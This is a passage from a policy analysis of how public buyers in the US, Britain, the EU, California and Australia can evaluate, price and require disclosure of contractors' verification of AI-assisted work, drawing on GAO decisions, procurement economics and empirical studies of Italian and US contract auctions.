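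GAO rejected the protest. An agency may consider something its request doesn't mention if it has a "clear nexus" with a stated criterion, and this request had asked bidders to show how they would maintain those procedures. By that reasoning, an agency could also reward a good plan for checking AI output, at least under a factor such as quality assurance, which was one of the eight areas in NOAA's request.

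But a bidder can't count on extra credit. TechGlobal had also promised to keep all the qualified staff already doing the work, with signed commitment letters, and NOAA gave it no extra credit. GAO left that judgment to the agency. A firm that pays for AI verification without being asked also risks getting no extra credit. Credit can also fail GAO's review if it has little connection to the request. PubKGroup says this happened when GAO found that strengths the Army gave a winning bidder rested on very weak reasoning. *GAO's Castro Decision*, by Bell, describes a similar 2025 ruling, in which GAO upheld a protest over audit and financial services for the Federal Election Commission, partly because the agency used unstated criteria.

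Evaluators may reward a firm that volunteers information about its AI checks, but they can't safely penalize a firm for omitting this information unless the solicitation asks for it.

### Evidence that evaluators can score

Solicitations that give points for how a contractor checks the AI it uses are hard to find. NOAA paid extra partly for the use of AI, but nothing in GAO's account suggests that NOAA asked how Reston had tested Gemini on help-desk procedures or who would review the changes. Britain's model questions about suppliers' AI are for information only, so the answers earn no points.

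An agency could ask bidders for a validation report on the task in the contract. The report would name the tool and its version, describe the test cases, explain who established the right answers, and list the errors and the limits that the firm set afterward. Evaluators shouldn't just reward the lowest error rate, because each firm picks its own test and can pick an easy one. Small tests are also weak evidence, since a tool that makes no mistakes in 60 cases could plausibly have a true error rate of up to about 5%. A marking guide could instead give points for a large test on relevant cases and for sensible limits on the tool. A firm that found six failures and limited the tool's use to avoid them would then score better than one that ran no test.

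Evaluators can also score a named reviewer. Part 15 lists personnel qualifications as a factor agencies can use to judge quality, and Article 67 allows European buyers to score the staff assigned to a contract when their quality can significantly affect the work. A reviewer's license and record of similar reviews are easy to check. But a firm may name an eminent expert who then reads very little, so the bid should state how many hours that person will spend on the contract.

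A priced review plan states those hours. In the invented example, B's £120,000 might buy 1,000 hours at £120 an hour, divided among the deliverables. Evaluators could compare the hours with the length and difficulty of the work, and notice if a rival had allowed only 50. European law favors this sort of detail because Article 67 requires that buyers be able to verify the information bidders supply against the criteria, and a schedule of hours is easier to verify than a statement of commitment to responsible AI.

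Giving every bidder the same test would help evaluators more than any of these documents. Part 15 lets agencies use sample tasks in oral presentations. The agency could give each bidder's reviewer the same AI-drafted chapter with ten planted errors and count how many each one finds in two hours. The agency can enforce a promise a firm makes in its presentation only if the promise is written into the contract.

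Bidders pay for all this before they know whether they will win, which is hardest on small firms. The agency can limit the cost by running the competition in stages. CMS first asked bidders only for their experience and received 11 responses. Six firms went on to the oral presentations and detailed proposals, and an agency could wait until that stage to request a validation report.

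## Whether price competition rewards speed over verification

A bid that includes the cost of checking AI output can lose a weighted competition if the evaluators can't see the checks. More broadly, price competition may steadily move public work toward firms that draft quickly with AI and skip the checks. Economists have studied the same problem for decades in road repairs, prisons and teaching, and have tested parts of it on public contracts.

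### The argument and its premises

The claim rests on four premises:

1. Verification costs money, mostly for the time of experienced staff.
2. When the buyer chooses a winner, it can't see which firms will verify their work.
3. Errors surface late or never, so a firm that skips verification seldom pays for them.
4. Price counts for a lot in the award.

If all four hold, a firm that plans to skip verification can underbid an equally skilled firm that plans to verify, and will win more often. The careful firm then has to cut its checks or lose work.

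Any of the premises can fail. Verification pays for itself when the firm would have to deal with an error before being paid, as when software fails the agency's tests and the firm has to fix it for free. The buyer can learn something about a firm's plans by asking for a priced review plan and writing the hours into the contract. Under qualifications-based selection (QBS), the fourth premise does not hold, at least until the fee negotiations.

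Whether the third premise holds depends on the product. A payroll program that miscalculates overtime will produce complaints within a month, but an undersized drain goes unnoticed until a storm, and an invented reference until a reader looks it up. *Optimal Procurement Design* (2025), a theory paper, gives custom software and transport systems as examples of purchases whose quality often stays uncertain until long after the supplier has finished.

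### Work that the buyer can't measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why paying for the measurable part of a job can harm the rest. Teachers paid according to their students' test scores may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't capture.

In their model a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the effort costs the worker more as the total grows. Take a consultant who drafts (d) and checks (v) for a client who can measure only the drafting. If the client pays a rate α for drafting, the consultant chooses d and v to maximize

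α × d − C(d + v)

where C is the cost of the total effort. An hour of checking adds nothing to the first term and raises the second, so a consultant who cares only about money does none. Raising α just produces more drafting.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without extra reward. Under that assumption, a flat wage can be the best contract, because a worker who gains nothing by favoring one task will divide the time as the employer asks. A fixed-price public contract also pays a set amount, but it has the opposite effect because the firm keeps whatever it saves by skipping checks.

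The two economists also found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. An agency could do this by paying one firm a fixed price to write a draft and a second firm by the hour to check it.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service itself, using prisons as their main case. In their model a manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). The contract is too vague to forbid the cuts. A private contractor keeps the savings and ignores the harm, so it carries on until another dollar of effort saves only a dollar:

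c′(e) = 1

The public would want it to stop earlier, when the saving minus the harm has fallen to a dollar:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

A consultancy might hire fewer or cheaper reviewers without breaking its contract, just as a prison contractor might hire fewer or cheaper guards. The basic model assumes that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the saving, but that may not hold when a firm skips verification of a drainage design.

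This argument depends on the buyer being unable to specify quality in the contract. A government would struggle to define a well-run prison in a clause. By contrast, it can easily require a licensed engineer to redo every calculation, but finding out whether the engineer did so is harder.

### When checking pays for the firm

A firm that cares only about money compares what verification costs with the losses it expects to avoid. Verification pays when

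q × (p₀ − p₁) × L > c

Here p₀ is the chance of a serious error without verification, and p₁ is the chance with it. If there is an error, q is the chance that the client finds it and holds the firm responsible, and L is what the firm then loses. Verification costs c.

In an invented example, verification costs $40,000 and cuts the chance of a serious error from 20% to 4%. An error that the client catches costs the firm $500,000 in damages and lost business. If the client caught every error, verification would save the firm an average of 0.16 × $500,000, or $80,000. Verification costs half that, so it is profitable only if the client catches more than 50% of errors.

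If the client catches only 10% of errors, a firm that verifies its work has to cover the $40,000 cost of verification plus $2,000 in expected losses from the errors that remain. A firm that doesn't verify has to cover only $10,000 in expected losses, so it can bid $32,000 less and make the same profit.

The loss matters as much as the chance of being caught:

| Firm's loss if the client catches the error | Share of errors the client must catch before checking pays |
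|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 25% |
| $500,000 | 50% |
| $250,000 | 100% |
| $100,000 | Checking never pays |

The last row is realistic when the client's only remedy is to recover part of the fee, as the Australian government did from Deloitte in 2025. If a firm had to return a quarter of its fee on a $400,000 contract, it would lose $100,000. Verification would save it at most $16,000 on average and cost $40,000. If the firm had to refund the whole fee, verification would save it money only if the client caught more than 62.5% of errors.

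Delay further weakens the incentive to verify. If the $500,000 loss arrives eight years later and the firm discounts future money at 7% a year, the loss is equivalent to about $291,000 today. The client would then have to catch 86% of errors to make verification worthwhile for the firm.

The public's calculation differs because the public bears the cost of an error whether or not anyone traces it to the firm. If that cost is also $500,000, the public gains $80,000 on average from $40,000 of checking, even if the client never catches anything.

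Competition worsens the problem when firms differ in how much they can lose. Suppose the client catches 60% of errors. An established firm with $500,000 at stake will verify, and must add $52,000 to its bid for checking and expected losses. A newcomer with $100,000 in assets would go bankrupt before paying more than that. It skips verification, adds $12,000 for expected losses, and can bid $40,000 less. The newcomer will tend to win a lowest-price competition because it has less to lose.

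Overconfident firms have a similar advantage. A firm that believes its AI tool makes serious errors 5% of the time, when the true rate is 20%, will see little value in checking its output and will bid low in good faith. Validation could correct that belief, but a firm that trusts its tool may see no reason to test it.

### Evidence from public contracts

None of the main studies of award methods measures whether bidders verify AI output. The contracts they cover date from 2000 to 2019, before generative AI became widely available. The studies can test whether price competition leads to other kinds of poor performance, but any conclusion about AI has to be inferred from those results.

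One test comes from the Italian city of Turin, which awarded most public works through average-bid auctions until 2003. Each bidder offered a discount from a maximum price, and a formula excluded the biggest discounts and picked a winner near the middle. After a bid-rigging scandal, the city switched to first-price auctions, in which the biggest discount wins unless the city's engineers judge it unreliable. The surrounding county followed two months later.

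Decarolis (2013), in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening*, compared Turin with similar administrations in northern Italy that kept the old system. The contracts were mostly simple roadworks with maximum prices between €300,000 and €5 million. The price estimates use roughly 570 to 1,360 auctions, depending on the comparison group.

In the city, winning discounts grew by 12 to 14% of the maximum price, saving about €180,000 per auction. But cost overruns grew by 4 to 7% of the maximum price, and delays grew by 19 to 39% of the contract length. The overruns therefore offset between a third and a half of the savings. *Awarding Price, Contract Performance, and Bids Screening* (2014), the published version, puts the share at half or more in its abstract.

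The county's discounts grew less, by about 8%, and its overruns and delays showed no statistically significant increase. It also took 35 to 59 days longer than before to award each contract, while the city took 24 to 34 days longer. Decarolis treats the extra days as a rough sign that the county examined low bids more closely. The county had other reasons to be careful, such as a less flexible budget, so the comparison can't prove that screening caused the difference.

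The effects on performance are also less certain than the effect on price. When Decarolis allowed each administration its own trend over time, the price effect shrank but remained, while the effects on overruns and delays lost statistical significance. Even after overruns, price competition lowered the final cost by about 8% of the maximum price compared with the old system.

The second test uses the $25,000 threshold for advertising US defense contracts online. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2026) compares contracts just above and below that threshold. The sample contains about 86,000 contracts worth $10,000 to $40,000, awarded to almost 30,000 firms from 2015 to 2019. Buyers nearly always chose the lowest quote that met the specification.

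Advertising a contract brought in about 60% more bids and lowered the price by 6%. It also raised the probability of a cost overrun by 7% and of a delay by 8%. The added overruns and delays came mainly from services and complex purchases, and hardly at all from simple goods. In simulations, the cheapest policy was to advertise almost every contract for simple goods and few complex contracts, which would save the Defense Department about $104 million a year.

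This study includes services, so it is closer to professional work than the study of Turin's roads. But engineering design makes up less than 0.1% of the sample, and a $25,000 contract rarely buys a major report. A bigger problem is that both studies measure performance by overruns and delays. A firm that skips verification delivers early and within budget, and its report or drawings may look complete. It would look like an excellent contractor by these measures, so the studies could miss skipped verification, the failure that matters most with AI.

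Carril and colleagues also found that the worse results came mostly from different firms winning contracts, and much less from the same firms doing worse work under pressure. If AI contracts follow that pattern, an agency would gain more from controlling who can bid than from urging bidders to be careful.

The third study suggests the opposite. In 2007 Acea, Rome's power and water utility, began scoring the contractors who maintained its electricity grid. Its engineers inspected randomly chosen worksites against 136 weighted safety and quality items. That December Acea announced that the scores would count for 25% in future competitions and price for 75%.

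Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini (2016), in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, analyzed 8,974 audits of 73 contractors over almost ten years. Before the Italian utility Acea announced that it would score contractors on past performance, they complied with about 25% of the items inspected. Compliance passed 80% before Acea held its first auction that counted the scores, and later settled at around 90%. Nearly every contractor improved. Prices didn't change significantly overall. They fell at first, as firms competed for work so that Acea would score them, and rose once firms had good scores. Firms that had been offering suspiciously low prices stopped doing so.

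Contractors improved faster on the items with more weight, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would have predicted. But customers also had fewer long blackouts, both than before and relative to customers of other Italian utilities. Blackouts weren't part of the score, so at least some of the improvement was real. The economists valued the benefits at €6.6 million from fewer blackouts, plus €3.5 to €5.3 million a year from safer worksites.

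Acea's scheme applies to AI better than the other two studies do because it measured what contractors did, without waiting for failures. Verification also produces records that an auditor could score, such as a reviewer's marked-up draft or a log of recalculated figures. But Acea was a large customer that sent its own engineers to the sites, and a department that commissions one report every three years has much less influence over the firm that writes it.

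An official who can choose which firms to invite can leave out one known for careless work. In *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo compared Italian public works contracts on either side of a value threshold below which buyers could more easily restrict who bid. When buyers had more discretion, the same firms were more likely to win repeatedly, but the results were no worse and may have been better. Decarolis and colleagues note that studies from different countries have reached similar conclusions, and suggest that procurement rules generally leave officials too little freedom.

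Officials probably need skill to use discretion well. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2018) found that, in US federal contracts for services and works, more competent purchasing offices had fewer delays, overruns and renegotiations. An office that knows nothing about AI could use its discretion to favor the firm with the most impressive demonstration.

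### What might keep firms checking anyway

Firms that sell to the government year after year risk losing future profit as well as one fee. If a discovered error would also cost the firm in the example another $500,000 in future profit, checking would be profitable once the client caught 25% of errors instead of 50%. This is a strong objection to the argument in the case of large consultancies and engineering firms with a few big public clients.

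An error still harms a firm's reputation only if someone finds it and remembers it. In 2021, the Defense Department required performance records for services and information technology contracts only if they were worth at least $1 million, so a careless $200,000 study may go unrecorded. European law also limits how buyers can use a firm's record. Acea stopped its scored auctions after 36 because its lawyers feared they broke EU rules, which base the award on the merits of the bid, not the bidder. It kept the audits and let its inspectors stop work over major violations.

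A buyer may be able to reward quality without scoring bidders' past performance. *Teaching an Old Dog a New Trick* (Albano, Cesi and Iozzi, 2017) uses a model of repeated auctions to show that a buyer can encourage quality it can't prove in court by adjusting its maximum price. A high maximum gives the winner profit that it risks losing if its work is poor, because the buyer can lower the maximum in later auctions. This works only if the buyer eventually notices bad work and expects to buy again.

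Professional liability insurance weakens a firm's incentive to verify its work because the insurer pays most of a claim. If the firm in the example has a $50,000 deductible, verification saves it at most $8,000 in expected payments. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a similar problem with fire insurance, which leaves homeowners with too little reason to prevent fires. An insurer can restore the incentive by charging careful firms less, but in this example the discount would have to be at least $32,000 even if the client caught every error. Insurance also strengthens the incentive in one way, since a client has more reason to pursue a claim if someone can pay it.

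AI may also make checking cheaper. If a second tool could check the work as well as human reviewers for $10,000, the check would pay for itself once the client caught 12.5% of errors. But two tools can miss the same errors. If the second tool cut the error rate only from 20% to 12%, the client would have to catch 25% of errors for the check to pay for itself. A firm that used human reviewers would still cost $30,000 more than one that used the tool, and a buyer who can't tell their work apart will prefer the cheaper firm.

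Better drafting tools reduce a firm's incentive to check their output. Suppose a new model makes serious errors only 5% of the time, and verification cuts that to 1%. If an error costs the firm at most $500,000, checking saves it at most $20,000 on average, which is now less than the check costs. For an ordinary report, the public might also consider the check not worth its cost. But if an error could cost the public $5 million, the same check would be worth $200,000 to the public.

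Paying by the hour removes the reward for skipping checks, because the firm earns money for each hour of review. Cost-plus contracts are similar, since they reimburse a supplier's costs and add a fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite work by Laffont and Tirole that attributes the use of these contracts partly to buyers' concern for quality. Decarolis cites work by Bajari and Tadelis arguing that cost-plus contracts suit complex projects and fixed prices suit simple ones.

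Under an hourly contract, a firm gains nothing by using AI to save time, and it may bill a slow review by a junior employee as careful verification. The agency has to supervise the hours, which takes staff it may not have. When bidders compete on hourly rates, price pressure favors the cheapest reviewers, who are usually the least experienced.

### Rejecting bids that are too low

European and British law lets a buyer question a suspiciously low price. Article 69 of Directive 2014/24 requires the buyer to ask for an explanation when a bid seems "abnormally low", a term it doesn't define. The bidder can point, for example, to an efficient method, its technical solutions, unusually favorable conditions or the originality of its proposal. The buyer may reject the bid only if the evidence doesn't satisfactorily account for the price. It must reject the bid if the price is low because the firm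 breaks environmental, social or labor law.

Under EU law, buyers can't rely on a formula alone to reject abnormally low bids. The Court of Justice ruled in *Fratelli Costanzo* (1989) that a buyer must first give the bidder a chance to explain its bid. Italy kept its automatic formula for smaller contracts. *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions* (Decarolis 2017) estimated that average-bid auctions, which use such a formula, fail to select the lowest bidder about two times in three and are typically less efficient than first-price auctions with screening.

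In Britain, section 19 of the Procurement Act 2023 lets a buyer disregard a bid whose price it considers abnormally low for performing the contract. The buyer must first notify the bidder and give it a reasonable opportunity to show that it can do the work for that price. If it does, the buyer can't reject the bid for being abnormally low.

After seeing the bids, the buyer can use the procedure to ask how AI-assisted work will be checked. A consultancy might explain that AI has halved its drafting hours, which is a legitimate reason for a low price. The buyer can then ask how many hours remain for review and who will do the review. It can't use the answer to award extra quality points that the published criteria don't allow, but it can judge whether the price covers the work.

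Screening bids takes time and staff. Turin's engineers rejected the lowest bidder when its explanation was unconvincing, and in a later sample of Italian first-price auctions buyers rejected the lowest bidder about 10% of the time. At the highest estimate, the extra screening would have cost the county about €19,000 per contract in engineers' time, well below what the county saved. Small administrations complained that they didn't have enough staff to screen bids. The 2014 abstract also reports that screening reduced the initial savings by a third, because bidders who expected scrutiny offered smaller discounts.

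Some economists would replace case-by-case judgment with a price floor. Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2022), in *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns*, studied markets in which the cheapest suppliers are the worst. They proposed a "lowball lottery auction", in which the price falls in steps and bidders drop out until it reaches a floor. If several remain, the buyer picks one at random. They estimated that this would have saved Italian buyers a few percentage points, counting overruns and delays (Kellogg Insight, *How to Award Contracts When You're Concerned about Quality*, 2024).

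A price floor limits how far a careless firm can underbid a careful one, but a firm that wins at the floor price can still skip the $40,000 check and keep the money. Another theoretical approach, closer to how agencies hire engineers, is to make take-it-or-leave-it offers to one seller after another. *Optimal Procurement Design* describes earlier work by Manelli and Vincent, who found that this may work better for the buyer than an auction when the buyer can't observe quality.

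Rules on abnormally low bids are also poorly suited to catching skipped verification, because the saving is too small. If a careful firm would charge $400,000, a firm that leaves out a $40,000 check can charge $360,000, and few buyers would find a 10% difference suspicious. Even if the buyer did ask, the firm could truthfully say that it can perform the contract for the price it offered, unless the contract requires verification.

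## Asking suppliers to disclose their use of AI

A buyer has to know that a firm uses AI before it can ask how the firm checks the output or write those checks into the contract. Governments have mostly started by asking suppliers to disclose their use of AI.

In Britain, *PPN 017* offers central government departments and their agencies three optional questions for bidders. In California, *Chapter 2300* of the Department of General Services' state contracting manual requires the same notice in every written solicitation, whatever the contract's value. Australia's federal government announced in its public service AI plan that firms on its management advice and staffing panels would have to declare any planned use of AI, according to the Oberon Review, a New South Wales newspaper. Panels are lists of firms already cleared to quote for government work.

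In the United States, OMB's memorandum M-25-22 tells federal agencies only to consider asking, though the General Services Administration has drafted a clause with disclosure duties of its own. Many state and local governments use the AI FactSheet, a set of 23 open questions for AI vendors. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, publishes it, and Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the results in *Disclosure or Marketing?*

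| | What triggers disclosure | What the supplier provides | When | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British central government | The buyer chooses to ask | A yes or no, with details | With the bid | Further checks or contract changes, but no effect on the score |
| California | Supplying generative AI, or using it on work with a material impact | A written notice | With the bid, and when AI use changes | Risk assessment, extra contract terms, rejection |
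| Australian federal panels | Any planned use in delivering the services | A statement of the planned use | With the quote | The agency assesses the risk |
| GovAI Coalition members | The agency asks, or the vendor wants to join | Answers to 23 questions | Usually before purchase | Each agency decides |

### Which uses count

The British question about delivery is whether AI or machine learning is "used as part of the products/services" being offered. A consultancy that drafts its report with a chatbot could answer yes, because drafting is part of its service, or no, because the report contains no AI. A buyer who wants to know about internal use would do better to ask which tasks the firm will do with AI.

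Australia's rule clearly covers the consultancy's chatbot, because it applies to any planned use of AI in delivering the services. Read literally, it also covers a grammar checker.

In 2024 the California Department of General Services introduced a similarly broad rule, telling bidders to notify the state if their solution or service included any generative AI, including AI from subcontractors. It narrowed the rule in February 2025. A bidder must now give notice if it will supply generative AI as a deliverable, or if it will use generative AI, even internally, to complete any part of a deliverable that "materially impacts" a state system's functionality, the risk to the state or the performance of the contract.

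*Artificial Intelligence Introduction*, a chapter of California's State Administrative Manual, defines "materially impacts". Its examples include using AI to draft reports "without human review", write source code, examine non-public data and help make decisions that affect public safety.

A consultancy could reasonably infer from the last example that it needn't disclose AI drafting if a person reads the draft. The state then wouldn't hear about the firms it has most reason to worry about, those whose review is quick and superficial. The definition itself is broader. It covers any work whose failure would be a material breach of contract, and delivering an unsound report might well be one. But the bidder alone decides whether its use counts, and it has an interest in deciding that it doesn't.

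The rule also covers only generative AI, which California defines as systems that produce synthetic content such as text, images or audio. It would apply to a chatbot that drafts the depot's drainage calculation but might not apply to a machine-learning model that predicts the peak flow as a single number, although an error in either tool's output would lead to the same undersized pipes.

### What the supplier has to say

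The other two British questions concern AI that a firm uses to write its bid, and both ask the firm to confirm that it has checked the AI-assisted text for accuracy. The question about delivery asks only for a description of how the firm's services use AI, so a department that relied on the model questions would not learn whether anyone would check the work done under the contract.

Until February 2025, California used a form called the *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* to ask bidders whether they or their subcontractors would use or offer generative AI. Bidders that answered no still had to sign it. The department retired the form in *Updated Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases* (2025) and explained in a summary of the changes that the duty to notify now rested with the bidder.

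Bidders with nothing to report no longer have to say so, and the department warns buyers that bids "may or may not include" a disclosure. If a bid has no disclosure, the buyer can't tell whether the firm doesn't use AI or missed the notice. A firm can also hide its use of AI without signing a false statement.

In May 2026, after the policy had ended, Caltrans still listed the old form among the documents for bidders on *A&E Contract Information*, its web page for engineering consultants. Govly, a site that collects public tenders, lists mandatory disclosure of generative AI among the requirements of a Caltrans contract for on-call engineers worth between $6.3 million and $10.2 million. Firms compete for that contract with statements of qualifications, so the evaluators could use the disclosure to prepare questions about a firm's methods. A signed answer from every firm, including those that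 answer no, would be more useful for this than the state's new notice.

### What the buyer does with the answer

The answers to Britain's model questions earn no points, but departments can use them to plan further checks on a supplier or to change the proposed contract terms. The policy has been stable. According to the UK Civil Service's summary for buyers, *PPN 017 (PA 2023)*, the note replaced a 2024 version. The government's list, *Procurement Policy Notes*, showed no revision of it by late November 2026.

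In *Did you use AI to write this tender?*, Sanchez-Graells criticized the same questions in the 2024 version. He argued that any use of AI in delivering a contract affects how the buyer should evaluate the bid, so buyers have a duty to score what bidders disclose about it. He allowed an exception where the buyer specifies only the performance it wants, but thought the bidder would then have to describe its method very thoroughly.

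That exception covers a lot of consultancy and engineering work, but Sanchez-Graells is still right that a plan to use AI affects the quality a buyer can expect. *PPN 017* lets a department act on this by writing its own questions about AI and scoring the answers, if it publishes in advance how it will score them.

In California, when a supplier discloses that it uses AI, the buyer must consult the agency's chief information officer before going ahead, and someone must complete the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025). The State Administrative Manual requires this assessment before award in nearly all purchases, with exemptions for items such as office furniture. The form rates the risk as low, moderate or high for the data, the use and the harm that a security breach could do, and the highest of these ratings applies to the whole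 system.

Using AI for the load-bearing specifications of a bridge is rated high risk. AI that supports other decisions is rated low risk if a qualified expert has verified its output against the original data, and moderate risk if not, as long as it handles no confidential or personal information. This gives firms a reason to verify, because a contract with a low rating normally needs neither a consultation with the technology department nor extra terms.

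The ratings are less convincing for some ordinary tasks. The low-risk examples include tools that summarize documents and tools that generate legal citations, which language models are prone to invent. In the first part of the form, which assigns the rating, officials record the product, the model and version, and the planned safeguards, but they don't have to record how often the tool gets the task wrong. The completed form is confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the rating was sensible.

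For moderate and high risks, the contract must include the *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025). The contractor must track the accuracy, relevance and bias of the AI's output over time, and share the measurements and the output when the state asks. The state may audit the output's quality at any time after reasonable notice, and it gets free access to security logs. The contractor must also put a digital watermark or similar marker on AI-generated content that materially affects a deliverable.

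These terms come close to requiring validation. An engineering firm that measured its tool's accuracy over time would probably notice that it kept failing on sites with mixed ground. But the terms let the firm choose the "suitable metrics", set no minimum accuracy, and allow the firm to rely on the tool before measuring anything.

At least one term is a poor fit for internal use, because it requires the contractor to track and disclose the quality of the data used to train the AI. A consultancy that subscribes to a commercial chatbot has no access to that data, so it might be in breach from the first day. The state evidently wrote this term for firms that build AI systems, and an official contracting with a consultancy would have to ignore it or negotiate an exception.

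After a contract is awarded, California's contract managers must look out for AI that the contractor hasn't disclosed and report it to the chief information officer, who decides what to do. They must also check AI deliverables for errors and fabricated content. Under the California Department of General Services' terms for technology contracts, the state may treat a failure to disclose as a breach if it materially affects the system, the risk or the contract's performance.

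### What vendors left out

Kuehnert and colleagues provide the best evidence on how suppliers answer questions about their AI. They collected 39 FactSheets that vendors had sent to the GovAI Coalition by October 2025. Two researchers separately scored each one against a transparency rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and resolved disagreements by discussion. Scores ran from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure). The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

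Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets earning the top score. Twenty-two earned the lowest score for their information on training data. Twenty-one gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure. Vendors that gave figures seldom described the test behind them. For example, one reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None had tested its system on a public dataset, so a city couldn't use the results to compare two products.

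Some vendors answered the question about performance with marketing figures, such as a 70 to 90% cut in the time it takes to write a report. A buyer might find that figure useful, but it doesn't show whether the reports are accurate.

The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes many completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, and vendors saw them as advertising but worried that competitors would read them. "Everything's FOIAed," one vendor said, referring to the law that opens US government records to the public. Many vendors build their products on another company's model and don't know what data that company used. The coalition mainly checks whether a FactSheet is complete, not whether it is accurate.

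These findings cover only 39 AI systems that vendors sell to governments, although hundreds of vendors have used the FactSheet. Some of the reasons for vagueness would be weaker for AI that contractors use internally. A consultancy has less reason to advertise its chatbot, and it would have less to fear from competitors if the agency kept its answer confidential. But it would know just as little about the training data, and it may have no test results to report because it never tested the tool on its own kind of work.

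### What a disclosure can and can't establish

An agency that knows about a supplier's use of AI can forbid or limit that use, or review the finished work differently. Buying for Victoria, the Australian state's guidance for public buyers, recommends that invitations require suppliers to disclose "if and how" they will use AI, and that contracts list the permitted uses. In its example, a supplier delivers a report containing factual errors and fake references and later admits that AI produced them. The buyer had expected the skilled staff named in the bid to write the report. If it had known about the AI, it could have refused consent or checked the references on delivery.

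A disclosure also gives officials a basis for further questions. One vendor in the FactSheet study wrote that it controlled bias through mandatory human review. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that a city could ask what the reviews involve. They conclude that FactSheets work better as the start of a conversation than as a way to judge a product, and recommend combining them with independent audits, pilots or tests.

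A disclosure doesn't show that anyone tested the tool. The engineering firm in the drainage example could truthfully write that it drafts runoff calculations with a named model and that a licensed engineer reviews every one. The agency would still need the firm's trial results to learn where the tool fails, and a marked-up calculation to judge the reviews.

California has since added other kinds of assurance, but they don't fill this gap. An executive order of March 2026 called for new certifications from state contractors. In describing them, the law firm Alston & Bird highlights illegal content, harmful bias and civil liberties, not accuracy. In September the governor signed a law on certifying independent organizations that review AI models and systems for safety risks, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Such a review might find that a model is dangerous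 in general, but it would be unlikely to test how well the model sizes drains.

### Objections to disclosure rules

Nearly all office software now contains some AI, so if a disclosure rule covered every use, every firm could answer yes and the buyer would learn nothing. In 2024 a California official told StateScoop that the state regarded small AI functions inside everyday products as "just a work productivity tool". A materiality test like California's excludes most of these trivial uses, but it lets each firm decide what is material. A buyer could avoid that by listing the tasks it cares about, such as calculations, cited sources, software code and any analysis that supports a recommendation. A firm that uses AI only to correct punctuation could then answer no without interpreting a definition.

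A more serious objection is that disclosure may penalize honest firms. Suppose 100 firms bid for an agency's contracts, 70 of them use AI, and only 40 of those disclose it. An agency that looks harder at those 40 will miss the other 30 users. Many of the 30 may not be lying, since managers in engineering firms often underestimate how much AI their staff use.

California's extra contract terms could make suppliers less willing to disclose their use of AI. Suppose measuring and recording the AI's output would cost a firm $20,000, and the firm expects $60,000 in profit from the contract before that cost. If it doesn't disclose and the state finds out, it loses the $60,000. On money alone, the firm does better by not disclosing unless the chance of discovery is above one in three.

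*PPN 017* warns British buyers not to discriminate against suppliers because of their answers about AI use, but suppliers may still suspect that buyers will. Sanchez-Graells thought that buyers who examined AI-assisted bids more closely than others might breach the duty to treat bidders equally, and that firms would have less reason to disclose their use of AI. He proposed asking all bidders to confirm that their bids are accurate, then using existing powers to exclude those that negligently mislead the buyer.

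Buyers could ask every bidder how it will verify calculations and sources, whether a person or an AI tool produced them. Careful firms would benefit from answering fully, especially if the buyer scored the answer. The question would also cover firms that don't know which AI tools their staff use. It can't wholly replace disclosure, because a reviewer who knows that a chatbot wrote a draft will look for invented references, which a human author would be unlikely to produce.

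Firms may also be more open when they don't expect punishment. An agency official in the FactSheet study described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew that the agency wasn't trying to catch it out. Such trust is easier to build with a vendor already in talks with a city than with 16 firms competing for one contract.

The last common objection is that disclosure forms become routine, and the FactSheets support this. Many vendors left fields blank, gave broken links or wrote that their governance processes were still "in progress". A firm that bids every week will probably write one paragraph about responsible AI and paste it into each bid. Narrower questions make this harder. If the buyer asks who will redo the drainage calculations and how long that will take, rather than asking for a general commitment to human oversight,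 the firm has to think about the contract.

Routine answers also go out of date. Caltrans's on-call engineering contract runs for three years, and a firm could change tools several times in that time. Buying for Victoria advises buyers to use contract terms that stop suppliers from introducing new AI without approval. For contracts that lack such terms, it suggests using any existing right to audit the supplier or request information. Sanchez-Graells thought the British policy should have paid more attention to these older contracts, because bidders for new ones often have reasons to mention AI themselves, such as explaining a low price, while a firm that starts using AI halfway through a contract does not.

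## The US federal clause for AI and the internal use it leaves out

No US federal disclosure rule goes as far as California's. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the whole federal government can order from, proposed a clause that would have gone further by requiring contractors to report every AI system they used in their work. The clause GSA put into force in October exempts AI that contractors use only internally.

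### What the White House memoranda require

GSA's clause builds on three OMB memoranda about AI that agencies use or buy. OMB issued two of them on April 3, 2025. M-25-21 covers agencies' own use of AI. It affects contracts indirectly, because agencies must assess the impact of high-impact systems and need facts from the supplier to do so. M-25-22 covers buying AI but excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally. It requires contract terms on privacy, data ownership and intellectual property. Suppliers may not train their commercial products on government data without the agency's explicit permission.

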